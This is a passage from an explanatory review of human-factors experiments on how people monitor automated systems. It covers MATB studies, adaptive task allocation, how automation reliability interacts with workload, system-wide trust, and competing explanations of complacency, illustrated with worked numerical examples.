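This supports the explanation, but the measure was how fast people responded to the symbols, and monitoring can slow another task without that task making monitoring worse. The 1979 and 1980 results also conflict on whether extra tracking impairs the performance of someone who is only watching. The earlier study had five people, so it is hard to know how seriously to take this conflict.

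The theory suggests that fuel management, which takes planning, should interfere with monitoring the MATB gauges more than tracking does. The 1993 and 1996 experiments didn't test this, because people always had both tasks or neither. The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues comes closer to doing so. In its other experiment, people did all three tasks by hand, and the computer then took over one of them for ten minutes at a time. When the computer handled either tracking or fuel management, people responded faster to gauge faults and caught more of them, although the improvement in detection fell just short of statistical significance.

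Removing only the tracking task increased the share of faults people caught, at least until they had practised for a while. So tracking competes with monitoring in the MATB, even if it mainly occupies the hands. This is probably because the target and the gauges are in different windows, so people can't look at both at once, however much mental capacity they have left. Designers could reduce this conflict by presenting some of the other work as sound.

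### Do pilots cope better?

Most of these experiments used students or other people who had never flown. Morrison includes a comparison of eight pilots and 12 non-pilots on the three MATB tasks. The pilots detected about 70% of faults when they monitored the gauges by hand and about 55% when the computer did it. According to Gawron, the detection rate for non-pilots in this line of research fell from 70% to less than 40%.

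Both groups showed the same pattern, as the researchers emphasized. But the pilots lost about 15 percentage points and the non-pilots at least 30, so flying experience may have protected the pilots to some extent. Pilots learn to keep moving their eyes around a panel while they do other things, which is the skill the MATB demands. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only eight pilots. One pilot who missed everything would have lowered the group's average by about nine points.

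Another study, described by Gawron, found that automation helped pilots detect failures. Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots in simulated landings with no view outside. In some landings the autopilot controlled everything, and in others the pilots controlled the aircraft's direction, its descent or both. The pilots missed failures only in what they were controlling by hand. They also took longer to notice failures when the simulated wind was rougher.

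This is the reverse of what Wickens and Kessel found with the joystick. William Rouse suggested in 1981 that both findings could be right. Controlling a system by hand helps a person notice a failure if the controls give useful clues and the person has enough attention left to use them, but otherwise it is just one more task. Following a target with a joystick leaves plenty of attention free, while landing an airliner blind in 30-knot gusts does not. Gawron interprets the conflicting studies similarly.

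Rouse's account can also explain the MATB results, in which handling the gauges by hand improves detection. Monitoring four gauges by hand adds no steering or calculation. The person only has to look at the gauges, which they should also do when the task is automated.

### Handing the gauges back for ten minutes

If people monitor better when they do the job themselves, a system could give the job back to them from time to time. Researchers call this *adaptive task allocation*. The computer and the person exchange tasks as conditions change.

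In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested adaptive task allocation with people who did tracking and fuel management by hand for three 30-minute sessions. The computer handled the gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes and then returned them to the computer. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few failures had to take over. A control group left the gauges to the computer throughout.

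All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of doing the task by hand, both adaptive groups detected more failures than the control group. In the version of the experiment that Morrison includes, with 18 non-pilots, the detection rate rose from about 35% before the manual period to an average of about 62% afterwards. The results were similar whether everyone took over or only the people who were doing badly. Experienced pilots benefited too.

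The improvement faded with time. In another experiment, people took over the gauges once in the second session and once in the third, and their detection stayed above its original level for the rest of the two hours. The researchers suggested that designers could choose how often to hand the task back based on how good the monitoring has to be.

It is still uncertain why ten minutes of manual control should help. It may have reminded people that the gauges were their responsibility. It also gave them practice at recognizing faults, since they had to find every fault themselves instead of only the few that the computer missed. Seeing so many faults in a short time may also have led them to expect more, which under the SEEV model would make them look at the gauges more often. A control group that spent the ten minutes watching a recording of faulty gauges, with no responsibility for correcting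 them, would help separate these explanations. If practice were the only reason, a longer training session beforehand would work just as well, without the need to interrupt the automation.

Handing the task back also has a drawback, because people miss faults that the computer would have caught. Suppose people detect 75% of faults when monitoring by hand, 35% of automation failures before the change and 62% afterwards. With 16 faults every ten minutes, the person and the computer together would correct the following numbers of faults.

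| | Reliability 87.5% | Reliability 56.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on, before the change | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| Ten minutes by hand | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Automation on, after the change | 15.2 | 13.3 |

With poor automation, the manual period is immediately worthwhile. With better automation, people miss 2.7 more faults during the manual period and about half a fault fewer every ten minutes afterward. The improvement would have to last 50 minutes to make up for those misses, but the 1996 experiment ended 40 minutes after people returned the gauges to the computer. The more reliable the automation, the less sense it makes to switch it off for practice, unless the system is likely to break down completely and leave the person with the whole job.

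Switching a task between person and computer very often may itself hurt performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, a computer took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in 20 minutes. Preliminary results showed worse performance with more switches. However, in half of the sessions people chose when to switch, so those who were struggling may have asked the computer to take over more often.

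A designer could avoid most of the drawbacks of a manual period by having the computer keep checking the gauges in the background. The computer would stay silent while the person looked for faults, and step in only if the person had not responded after, say, eight seconds. The person would get the same practice, and the computer would still catch most of the faults they missed.

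## How does the reliability of the automation change the effect of complexity?

People who supervise reliable automation have few failures to find and little reason to keep looking. Extra gauges, harder displays or other tasks might therefore impair fault detection more when the automation rarely fails than when it fails often. The few experiments that varied both complexity and reliability don't settle whether this happens, partly because reliable automation produces so few failures to study.

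### How an interaction differs from two separate effects

In statistics, two factors have an *interaction* when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. In the invented detection rates below, people always do worse when the task is complex and when the automation rarely fails, but only the second pair of rows shows an interaction.

| | Simple task | Complex task | Cost of complexity |
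|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects: automation often fails | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Separate effects: automation rarely fails | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Interaction: automation often fails | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Interaction: automation rarely fails | 60% | 25% | 35 points |

If reliability and complexity have separate effects, a designer can measure how much complexity impairs fault detection using automation that often fails, and expect the same impairment in service. With an interaction like this one, the same test would show less than half of the impairment.

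Complexity and reliability can interact in their effect on detection rates even if people respond to complexity in the same way at both levels of reliability. Suppose a person monitoring unreliable automation looks at a failed gauge four times on average before the time limit, and that doubling the number of gauges halves those looks, as does making the automation reliable. By the scanning formula, doubling the gauges then lowers detection from 98% to 86% with unreliable automation and from 86% to 63% with reliable automation, drops of 12 and 23 points. If the person starts with one look instead of four, the pattern reverses, and the drops are 24 and 17 points. The direction of an interaction can therefore depend on how often people looked at the gauges to begin with.

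The answer also depends on whether researchers score the person alone or the person and the automation together. Suppose complexity lowers the person's own detection rate by 20 percentage points at every level of reliability. The share of all faults caught by either the person or the automation then falls by 2.5 points at 87.5% reliability and by 8.75 points at 56.25%, because unreliable automation leaves more faults to the person. Complexity therefore appears more harmful with unreliable automation when the two are scored together, even though the person's own detection rate shows no interaction between complexity and reliability.

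### Six targets or eight

In *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998) had 20 people follow either six or eight moving targets, such as ships, on a screen. Every 40 seconds a new set of signals arrived, some from the targets and some spurious, and people had to match each target to its new position. They could assign any target to an automatic tracker and take it back if the tracker lost it. Each person spent two days with a tracker that could follow about 89% of targets and two days with one that could follow about 60%. Half of them used the better tracker first, but the order made no difference to performance.

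The first two columns of figures below show results averaged over the two orders. The last two are rough estimates of how many of the targets that the tracker couldn't follow were followed by the person.

| Tracker | Targets followed, of 6 | Targets followed, of 8 | Person's share, of 6 | Person's share, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% reliable | 94% | 92% | 46% | 25% |
| 60% reliable | 90% | 81% | 74% | 53% |

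The two extra targets lowered overall performance by about 2 points with the better tracker and 8 or 9 with the worse one. McFadden and colleagues found reliable effects of both the number of targets and the tracker's reliability, but did not report a test of the interaction. The estimates suggest that there may be no interaction in people's own performance. The share they did of the work left to them fell by about 20 points with either tracker, and the overall drop was larger with the worse tracker because it left them more to do.

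The close match is partly luck. There were only ten people for each number of targets, and a change of half a point in the combined score would move the estimate for the better tracker by about 5 points. The estimates also assume that people assigned every target to the tracker, although they assigned roughly 80 to 95%. They also ignore that a person had to find a target before the tracker could follow it. The experiment measured how well people kept up with targets, so it is only indirect evidence about how well people notice faults.

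In McFadden and colleagues' study, 17 of the 20 people with six targets used the tracker about equally at both levels of reliability. The researchers had expected them to give up on it when it became less reliable, since they could nearly manage by hand.

An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to fault detection. Eight people followed eight targets using trackers with three levels of reliability. When two targets passed close together, the tracker sometimes swapped them, and the mistake was often visible as an odd kink in a target's path. Among the four people who relied on the tracker most, uncorrected swaps rose from 1.8% of targets with the least reliable tracker to 4.3% with the most reliable one. In the scenario with the most near-collisions, they rose from 1.3% to 10.9%. People usually had time to check, and McFadden and colleagues concluded that the participants were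 not monitoring a reliable tracker adequately.

That may be right, but the researchers made the tracker more reliable by having it search a wider area around each target, which also makes it more likely to pick up the wrong signal. The most reliable tracker handled more targets too, so people may have had more mistakes to correct as well as being worse at correcting them.

### Workload and imperfect alerts

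The clearest interaction between reliability and complexity comes from simulated drone flights. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) asked 39 student pilots to fly a route, search the ground for camouflaged targets and monitor gauges showing the aircraft's health. Ten gauge failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds, some during simple flying and others while the pilot was inspecting a target through the camera.

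One group had no help with the gauges. The other three heard an alert, which was perfect for one group and imperfect for two. The "miss-prone" alert missed three of the ten failures and raised one false alarm. The "false-alarm-prone" alert missed one failure and raised three false alarms.

| | No alert | Perfect | Miss-prone | False-alarm-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
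| Detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 58% | 42% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 14.8 s | 23.3 s |

High workload did not reduce detection with a perfect alert, but it reduced detection by 8 percentage points with no alert and by 42 or 58 points with an imperfect one. The interaction between workload and alert condition was statistically significant for both detection and response time. Response times are useful here because every group detected everything at low workload, which could have hidden differences between the groups.

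This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented table, but the scores here include failures that the alert announced. The perfect score of the group with perfect alerts therefore doesn't show how those pilots would have coped with a silent failure. They spent only 5.7% of their looking time on the gauges during simple flying, compared with 13% for pilots with no alert and 18.6% for those whose alert was prone to misses. If their alert had failed for the first time while they were busy with the camera, they might well have missed the failure.

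The two imperfect alerts also show how much a single reliability figure can leave out. Wickens and colleagues rated both as 60% reliable, counting false alarms as errors. The alert prone to false alarms handled 90% of faults correctly, compared with 70% for the other, yet its users detected the fewest failures. They were slow to believe it, taking 16 seconds to look at the gauges when it sounded at high workload, while pilots with the other alerts took about four. Vreuls and colleagues had predicted this effect of false alarms.

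A larger study varied both workload and reliability and found little effect of reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*, Foroughi and colleagues had 96 people watch three automated displays at once. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and everyone worked at both low and high workload. People detected fewer automation failures at high workload, but they detected about the same share on all three displays. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms.

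Detection hardly changed with reliability overall, so a large interaction would require reliability to help people at one workload and hurt them at the other, which seems unlikely. But the same people watched all three displays side by side, so the result shows only how they treated the displays relative to each other, not what would happen if every display on the panel became more reliable.

In *When automation fails* (2025), Stasch and Mack automated a competing task, tracking, instead of the gauges. Forty-eight people did all four tasks of the MATB, with the tracking done by hand, by automation that never failed, or by automation that failed half the time. In some conditions, Stasch and Mack told participants that the weather was stormy and tracking came first, and in others that all tasks mattered equally. To reinforce the instruction, the researchers also scored participants on how often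 their gaze moved between tasks.

People responded correctly to an average of 5.4 gauge and warning-light signals per trial when all tasks mattered equally and 4.7 when tracking took priority. They averaged 4.8 when they tracked by hand, 5.1 with the unreliable automation and 5.2 with the reliable automation. Only the reliable automation gave a statistically significant improvement over manual tracking. There was no sign of an interaction between priority and reliability. The experiment also supports a suspicion raised by the different instructions in the radar and MATB studies, that people neglect gauges partly because researchers tell them to put other work first.

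### One unreliable aid among several

Foroughi and colleagues also tracked people's eyes and found that they looked almost equally at the three displays throughout the experiment. If faults were equally common on each, the automation on the 70% reliable display failed six times as often as on the 95% reliable one, so we might expect people to have checked that display more.

Foroughi and colleagues attributed this to *system-wide trust*, the tendency to treat several automated aids as one system that is reliable or unreliable as a whole. With *component-specific trust*, people instead judge each aid separately. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust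 also loses trust in the car's other automated systems.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), David Keller and Stephen Rice had 36 people steer a simulated drone while monitoring two gauges, each with an automated aid of different reliability. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall impression.

With only two gauges, the less reliable aid makes up half of the system, which may be why it affects how people treat the whole system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments with more gauges. Rice and Geels used four gauges and no steering task, with one imperfect aid and three perfect ones. Geels-Blair and colleagues used eight gauges, and only one aid was ever imperfect, at 70% reliability. The unreliable aid affected how people treated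 the others in both experiments, and its false alarms had a stronger effect than its misses.

People who judge a panel by its average reliability will check the reliable gauges more than necessary and the unreliable one too little. The neglect of the unreliable gauge could grow with the number of gauges. Suppose the automation is 70% reliable on one gauge and perfect on the rest. The average reliability is 85% with two gauges, 92.5% with four and 96.25% with eight. With eight gauges, someone who goes by the average expects automation failures on the bad gauge about an eighth as often as they occur. Each added reliable gauge makes the unreliable one harder to recognize, so this is one way the number of gauges and reliability could interact.

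How much an even scan costs depends on workload. Take three displays with the reliabilities that Foroughi and colleagues used, the same number of faults on each, half-second looks and a ten-second limit. The scanning formula gives these overall detection rates:

| Share of time on the displays | Equal looks at each | Best possible division |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 89% |
| 10% | 49% | 59% |

A person with a fair amount of time loses only about 3 points by looking equally at all three displays, so there is little reason to divide their looks differently. A busier person loses 10 points. But the best division for the busier person involves never looking at the 95% display, which would be a very poor choice if a failure there could cause a crash. Looking equally at all three can be sensible when people don't know which failure would do the most harm.

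People may also scan evenly because they haven't yet learned which aid is worse. After 20 faults on each of two displays, an 85% reliable aid will have failed three times on average and a 95% reliable one once. But in about a fifth of cases, the better aid will by chance have failed at least as often as the worse one. People also learn only from failures they notice, so a neglected display can look more reliable than it is. An aid can also get worse during use, and *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have to infer this if nothing alerts them. To test whether even scanning comes from system-wide trust or from not knowing which aid is worse, a researcher could tell people the exact reliability of each aid and see whether they still looked at all of them equally.

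Rice and colleagues also found signs of system-wide trust in two surveys. In the first, 94 people imagined a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, or the same flight without the mishap, and rated their trust in five devices on the aircraft. In the second, 120 people answered questions about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light. Trust fell in devices unrelated to the fault, but by different amounts, so people still distinguished between devices to some extent. We also can't tell from the surveys whether people who say they trust the landing gear less would check it more.

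### Does detection fall as reliability rises?

Other experiments varied reliability but kept task complexity constant. They show how reliability affects people who are already busy, but they can't show whether it changes the effect of complexity.

Linda Onnasch, Stefan Ruff and Dietrich Manzey tested 65 engineering students on the MATB gauge, tracking and fuel tasks for 30 minutes. They reported the experiment in both *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012) and *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (2014), so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Four groups of 13 had a red alert for gauge faults, and a fifth group had no alert. The alert never raised a false alarm but missed some faults. Whether or not the alert came on, people had to find the faulty gauge and press its key.

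| Reliability of the alert | 68.75% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the alert missed, per person | 15 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Share of these that people caught | 75% | 71% | 58% | 51% |
| Share of all faults caught with the alert's help | 91% | 92% | 93% | 96% |

People with no alert caught 73% of faults. Every group with an alert did reliably better overall, even though the group with the most reliable alert caught only half of the faults that the alert missed. This agrees with Wickens and Dixon's review of 22 studies, which Onnasch and colleagues summarize. In that review, the person and the automation together did better as the automation's reliability rose, but they did worse than a person alone when its reliability was below about 70%.

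The students with the least reliable alert clearly benefited, but they looked at the gauges more and more during the session, as people with no alert did, and less at the tracking task. Their tracking got worse while everyone else's improved. Onnasch and colleagues attributed this to the students' efforts to make up for a poor alert. But this group started with the best tracking and ended level with the others, so some of the decline may only reflect an unusually good start.

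Other studies with the MATB also found poorer monitoring of more reliable automation. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested 120 people whose automation handled 25%, 50% or 87.5% of gauge faults. People with the least reliable automation detected 59% of its failures, while the other two groups averaged about 44%. Half of the participants had practised with the automation for 30 minutes and half for an hour, and both halves detected 49% of failures. Ferraro, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance*, found the same effect of reliability, as Bailey and Scerbo had at much higher levels of reliability.

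Whether reliability is constant or variable may matter as much as how high it is, as the 1993 MATB experiment suggested. In Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, 80 people did the same three tasks and detected 41% of failures when reliability was constant at 87.5%, and 59% when it varied. Those with variable automation also raised more false alarms, so some of their advantage may have come from a greater readiness to press the key.

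Short periods of manual work might help most when automation is highly reliable, if reliability makes people stop looking. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested this with automation that was 30%, 60% or 90% reliable. The study extended several earlier ones, including Oakley, Mouloua and Hancock (2003). People detected more faults during five-minute periods of manual control, but the improvement didn't last after the automation resumed. With nine people in each condition, Jones could have detected only a very large difference between the levels of reliability.

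### Why rare failures are hard to study

In the alert experiment, detection fell from 75% to 51% as reliability rose, but the difference was not statistically significant. The small number of unannounced faults under the most reliable alert helps to explain why. The 13 people in that group each had just one every ten minutes, and together they caught 20 of 39. The group with the least reliable alert caught 146 of 195. Reliability may have had no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The second explanation is more plausible because detection fell with each increase in reliability.

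An interaction is even harder to detect, because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose a researcher tests four groups of *n* people, one for each combination of low or high complexity and low or high reliability. Each person has one failure to find, and about half of them find it. The standard error of each group's detection rate is 0.5/√*n*, and the standard error of the interaction is twice that, or 1/√*n*. With 20 people per group, the interaction's standard error is 22 percentage points. That is larger than the interaction in the invented table at the start, which is 20 points because the drop in detection caused by complexity grows from 15 points to 35. The researcher would need 400 people in each group to reduce the standard error to 5 points.

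Giving each person ten failures instead of one would help experiments a great deal, but the automation would then fail more often than most people would accept in real use. At the usual MATB rate of 16 faults in ten minutes, automation that is 99.9% reliable fails about once in ten hours. Experiments with automation that is 25% or 60% reliable are much easier to run, but applying their results to an autopilot requires a large extrapolation. People who have come to expect failures may cope with extra gauges better than people who have never seen a failure.

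Studies also disagree because raising reliability usually makes failures rarer too, which leaves the effects of trust and rarity mixed together. To separate them, an experimenter could hold the number of failures constant by changing the number of faults:

| Reliability | Faults in ten minutes | Failures for the person to catch |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 87.5% | 16 | 2 |
| 93.75% | 32 | 2 |

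Half the people at each reliability level would monitor only the gauges, and half would also do the tracking and fuel tasks. Everyone would have the same number of failures to find, so if the other tasks lowered detection most at 93.75% reliability, the rarity of failures couldn't be the reason. The automation would have to correct faults without its usual red light, because 30 flashes in ten minutes would draw people's eyes to the gauges far more often than six.

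## Is a missed fault a sign of over-trust or of limited attention?

A person who misses an automation failure may have trusted the automation too much, or may have been looking at something that mattered more. They may also have looked at the faulty gauge and not reacted, because they had learned from long experience that the automation corrects its own faults. A record of key presses looks the same in all these cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to know where people looked and how often they should have looked.

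### What researchers mean by complacency

In everyday use, complacency is a smug or careless attitude. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wanted a meaning that researchers could test. Their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), defines it by three conditions:

- a person is monitoring an automated system;
- the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate;
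- performance suffers visibly, usually because the person misses a failure or responds very late.

Neither a trusting attitude nor a missed failure is enough on its own to meet this definition. Meeting it also depends partly on luck, because a pilot who ignores a gauge for a whole flight counts as complacent only if something fails during that flight.

Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to competition for attention. People shift their attention from automated tasks to manual ones, because a neglected manual task visibly goes wrong while an automated task usually keeps working. With reliable automation this rarely has bad consequences, so people have little reason to shift their attention back until they notice a failure. In the MATB they may never notice one, because the gauges reset themselves.

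According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Singh and colleagues likewise found that an extra half-hour of training made no difference to detection. The review also connects complacency to *automation bias*, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. The drone pilots who seldom looked at the gauges because they had a perfect alert were at risk of the second kind of error.

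On this account, a missed fault can reflect both over-trust and limited attention. People can't watch everything, and their trust in the automation helps determine what they neglect. Over-trust means they neglect the automation more than they should. If people decide how much time to spend on an automated panel by how well the automation has been doing, they won't spend more time on it when it gains more gauges, so they will look at each gauge less often.

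### When missing a fault is the right choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed fault is not evidence of complacency. Even a person who checks each gauge at the best possible rate will miss some faults, because they can't look everywhere at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out that rate and show that the person looked less often. Moray and Inagaki also disliked what the word implies. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as writing that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

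An invented example shows how a careful person can rightly neglect a gauge. Someone flies an aircraft by hand, manages its fuel, answers the radio and has one automated gauge to check. Two-thirds of each hour is quiet and one-third is busy. The automation fails at random moments, twice an hour on average, and each failure lasts 30 seconds, so one look every 30 seconds is enough to catch every failure.

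Missing a failure loses 200 points. Looking at the gauge lowers the score on the other tasks by 1 point in quiet periods and by 10 points in busy ones, when a moment's inattention lets the aircraft drift off course. There are 120 half-minutes in an hour and two failures, so a look has a 1 in 60 chance of finding a failure. It therefore saves 200/60, or about 3.3 points, on average, which is more than it loses in quiet periods and less than it loses in busy ones.

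| Strategy | Looks per hour | Failures caught | Cost of looking | Cost of misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 0 | 0% | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Look only in quiet periods | 80 | 67% | 80 | 133 | 213 |
| Always look | 120 | 100% | 480 | 0 | 480 |

The best strategy is to ignore the gauge whenever the other tasks get busy, and a careful person who follows it misses a third of failures. A complacent person who also skips every other look in quiet periods misses two-thirds. A single miss is only twice as likely from the complacent person, so it is weak evidence of which one an observer is watching. Experiments with one or two failures per person have this problem. In 1996, people doing all three flight tasks caught 58% of the rare failures, which could be well below the best they could have done or close to it.

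The result depends heavily on the penalties. If the penalty for a missed failure were more than 600 points, checking the gauge would be worthwhile even in busy periods, and neglecting it would be a mistake. On Flight 401 a missed descent could kill 176 people, and a glance at the altimeter would have interrupted the crew's work on a light bulb for only a second, so Moray and Inagaki's objection doesn't excuse that neglect. In most experiments the penalties are less clear, because researchers rarely tell people how many fuel errors are as bad as one missed gauge fault.

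In the same example, suppose the two failures an hour are spread over four gauges and each look covers one gauge. A look then saves only about 0.8 points on average, fewer than it loses even in quiet periods, so the best strategy is to stop checking. Detection would fall from 67% to zero even though the person had made no error of judgement. If each of the four gauges fails twice an hour instead, every look is worth as much as before, and the person should look four times as often.

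### Where people looked

Few studies of complacency had recorded both where people looked and how much they trusted the automation. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson did both in an experiment published in Vincenzi's 2004 conference proceedings. They repeated the 1993 MATB experiment as closely as they could, with 24 people who had never used the simulation. The automation's reliability stayed high for six people, stayed low for six, and followed the variable schedule for the other 12, half of whom started at the higher level. An eye tracker recorded participants' gaze 30 times a second for two hours. After each half-hour session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in doing each task themselves.

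People whose automation was always highly reliable detected the fewest failures, and eye tracking showed that they also went longest between looks at the gauges. Across all the groups, longer gaps between looks went with lower detection (a correlation of −0.57). Parasuraman and colleagues, however, had seen no systematic difference in scanning when they informally watched their own participants on video.

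Bagheri and Jamieson nevertheless doubted that these people were complacent. Their looks became less frequent during the first half-hour but then more frequent, moving towards the rate of the other groups. Complacency should get worse the longer the automation works well. Their trust ratings were no higher than anyone else's. They also tended to have the least confidence in their own monitoring, although the difference was just short of statistical significance. They knew that the automation was imperfect and had seen few failures, so they may have suspected that they were missing some and begun to look more often.

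The evidence for this argument is thin. The shrinking gaps matter only if the high-reliability group changed differently from the others, and the test for that difference was not significant. The trust comparison had a power of 0.3, so it would have missed a real difference about seven times in ten. Among all 24 people, those who trusted the automation more looked at the gauges less often (a correlation of 0.34 between trust and the gap between looks) and caught fewer failures (−0.39). Over-trust would produce that pattern, but so would the reverse process, in which people who rarely look see few failures and therefore have little reason to lose trust.

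One of Bagheri and Jamieson's results contradicts the 1993 experiment. People whose automation had a constant reliability of 56.25% did about as well as people with variable automation, whereas in 1993 they did as badly as people with a constant 87.5%. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected a difference in procedure, since they couldn't find every detail of the original. The instructions could be that difference, because they describe the three tasks as equally important, while the 1993 instructions put tracking and fuel first. People who see seven failures in ten minutes may start checking more often only if they think the gauges matter.

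### What is the right rate of looking?

This experiment compared people with each other rather than with an ideal standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) then provided the standard that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the MATB tasks, so that a researcher can compare where a person actually looks with the strategy that has the lowest penalty.

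In the sampling model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to their earlier data, they found that participants whose automation was constantly highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than the others, but had improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson again concluded that complacency didn't explain these participants' poor detection of faults.

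In the invented example, a look is worth less when failures are rarer, so a person should check reliable automation less often. A standard based on how fast the pointers move, like Senders's rule, would not account for reliability, which is odd. This is because the pointers move in the same way whether the person or the automation corrects the faults. A researcher who judges by the value of a look could find that a person checks often enough, while one who judges by pointer speed could call the same person complacent.

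Defenders of the concept of complacency can accept most of these findings. Parasuraman and Manzey's definition requires only that people check too rarely, not that they check less over time. By that definition, the high-reliability group's monitoring, which hurt its performance, is evidence for complacency even if the group later improved.

Researchers can also show that people looked too little without deciding how much a miss matters relative to other errors. In the 2004 experiment, as in the 1993 one, people with variable automation caught more failures than people with constantly reliable automation, and they did not do measurably worse on their other tasks. This was true even in the ten-minute blocks when the automation was 87.5% reliable for both groups. If one group can catch more failures without doing worse on other tasks, the other group could have done better too, however many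 points a miss is worth.

This argument is strong, but a critic could raise two objections. First, with six people in each group, a small loss in tracking could easily have gone unnoticed. Second, people with variable automation had more failures to find, so they had better reason to check often. Each group may have behaved sensibly given what it had seen. The group with constant automation would then have checked less often than a fully informed observer would recommend, but no less often than its own experience justified. Whether that counts as complacency depends on whether people are judged by what they should do with full information or with the information they have.

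Only the second standard is a fair basis for blame. If people check too rarely because the system doesn't show them its failures, redesigning it can fix the problem more effectively than telling them to be more vigilant.

### Learning not to respond

Both explanations so far treat monitoring as a kind of decision, good or bad. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky proposed a simpler cause, that operators learn not to respond while the automation works. Their connectionist model simulates this learning on a computer, using simple units whose connections grow stronger or weaker with experience.

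On this account, when a person practices by hand in a MATB session, pressing a key each time a pointer strays strengthens the connection between the two. Once the computer takes over, it corrects stray pointers while the person does nothing, so the person learns to connect a stray pointer with doing nothing. When the automation fails, the stray pointer looks much as it did before, and the person follows the newer habit. A period of manual control rebuilds the older habit.

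In a simplified version of this process with invented numbers, the tendency to respond lies between 0 and 1. It moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each fault that the person corrects, and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each fault that the computer corrects. With 16 faults in ten minutes and a reliability of 87.5%, a tendency that starts at 1 falls on average to 0.29 after ten minutes and 0.13 after thirty. Ten minutes of manual control then raise it to 0.84. These figures assume that the person catches every automation failure. Missing one would further reinforce not responding, so the real decline would be steeper.

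Farrell and Lewandowsky's model reproduces the effect of task complexity, as well as the basic drop in detection, the effect of variable reliability and the benefit of returning control to the person. In the simplified version, complexity could matter because responses to different tasks compete. If *w* is the tendency to respond to the gauge and *c* is the combined pull of everything else, suppose that the person responds in time with probability *w*/(*w* + *c*). Taking *c* as 0.02 when the gauges are the only task and 0.3 when there are two others gives these detection rates:

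| | By hand (*w* = 1) | 56.25% reliable (*w* = 0.44) | 87.5% reliable (*w* = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges only | 98% | 96% | 87% |
| Gauges, tracking and fuel | 77% | 60% | 30% |

A weak habit is enough to catch a fault when there are no other tasks, but it usually fails when there are. Other tasks lower detection by 21 points when the person works by hand and by more than 50 when the automation is highly reliable. Learning of this kind would therefore produce the interaction between complexity and reliability that has been hard to measure in experiments. The numbers resemble the MATB results only because it was easy to choose numbers that did, so the resemblance is not evidence for the theory.

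The simplified version also makes some wrong predictions. It gives people with variable automation an average tendency of about 0.28, midway between the values for the two constant schedules, but in the 1993 experiment they did better than people on either constant schedule. Since the published model reproduces that result, it must do more than average a person's experience. The simplified version also makes the benefit of manual control fade too quickly. Ten minutes of automation bring the tendency back down from 0.84 to 0.26, whereas the improvement in the 1996 experiment on adaptive task allocation lasted at least 40 minutes.

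An explanation based on learned habits leaves out much of what the other explanations cover. A habit of this kind forms in the same way however serious the consequences of a miss. The habit doesn't change when someone tells the person that the automation has become unreliable or that the gauges now come first, although Stasch and Mack found that people do respond to instructions about priorities. The explanation also doesn't distinguish a person who never looked at a gauge from one who looked and did nothing. If habit were the only cause, the people with constantly reliable automation in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment should not have started looking more often after half an hour, when the automation was still correcting nearly every fault.

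### Observations that would tell them apart

Recording gaze while adding gauges would separate the explanations better than detection rates can. In the earlier example, with two failures an hour on every gauge, three hypothetical people could monitor the panel. An efficient person follows the best strategy. An over-trusting person looks 40 times an hour, however large the panel is. A person with a learned habit looks as often as the efficient one but responds to only half of the faults they see.

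| | 1 gauge | 2 gauges | 4 gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient: looks per hour | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Efficient: failures caught | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Over-trusting: looks per hour | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Over-trusting: failures caught | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| Learned habit: looks per hour | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Learned habit: failures caught | 33% | 33% | 33% |

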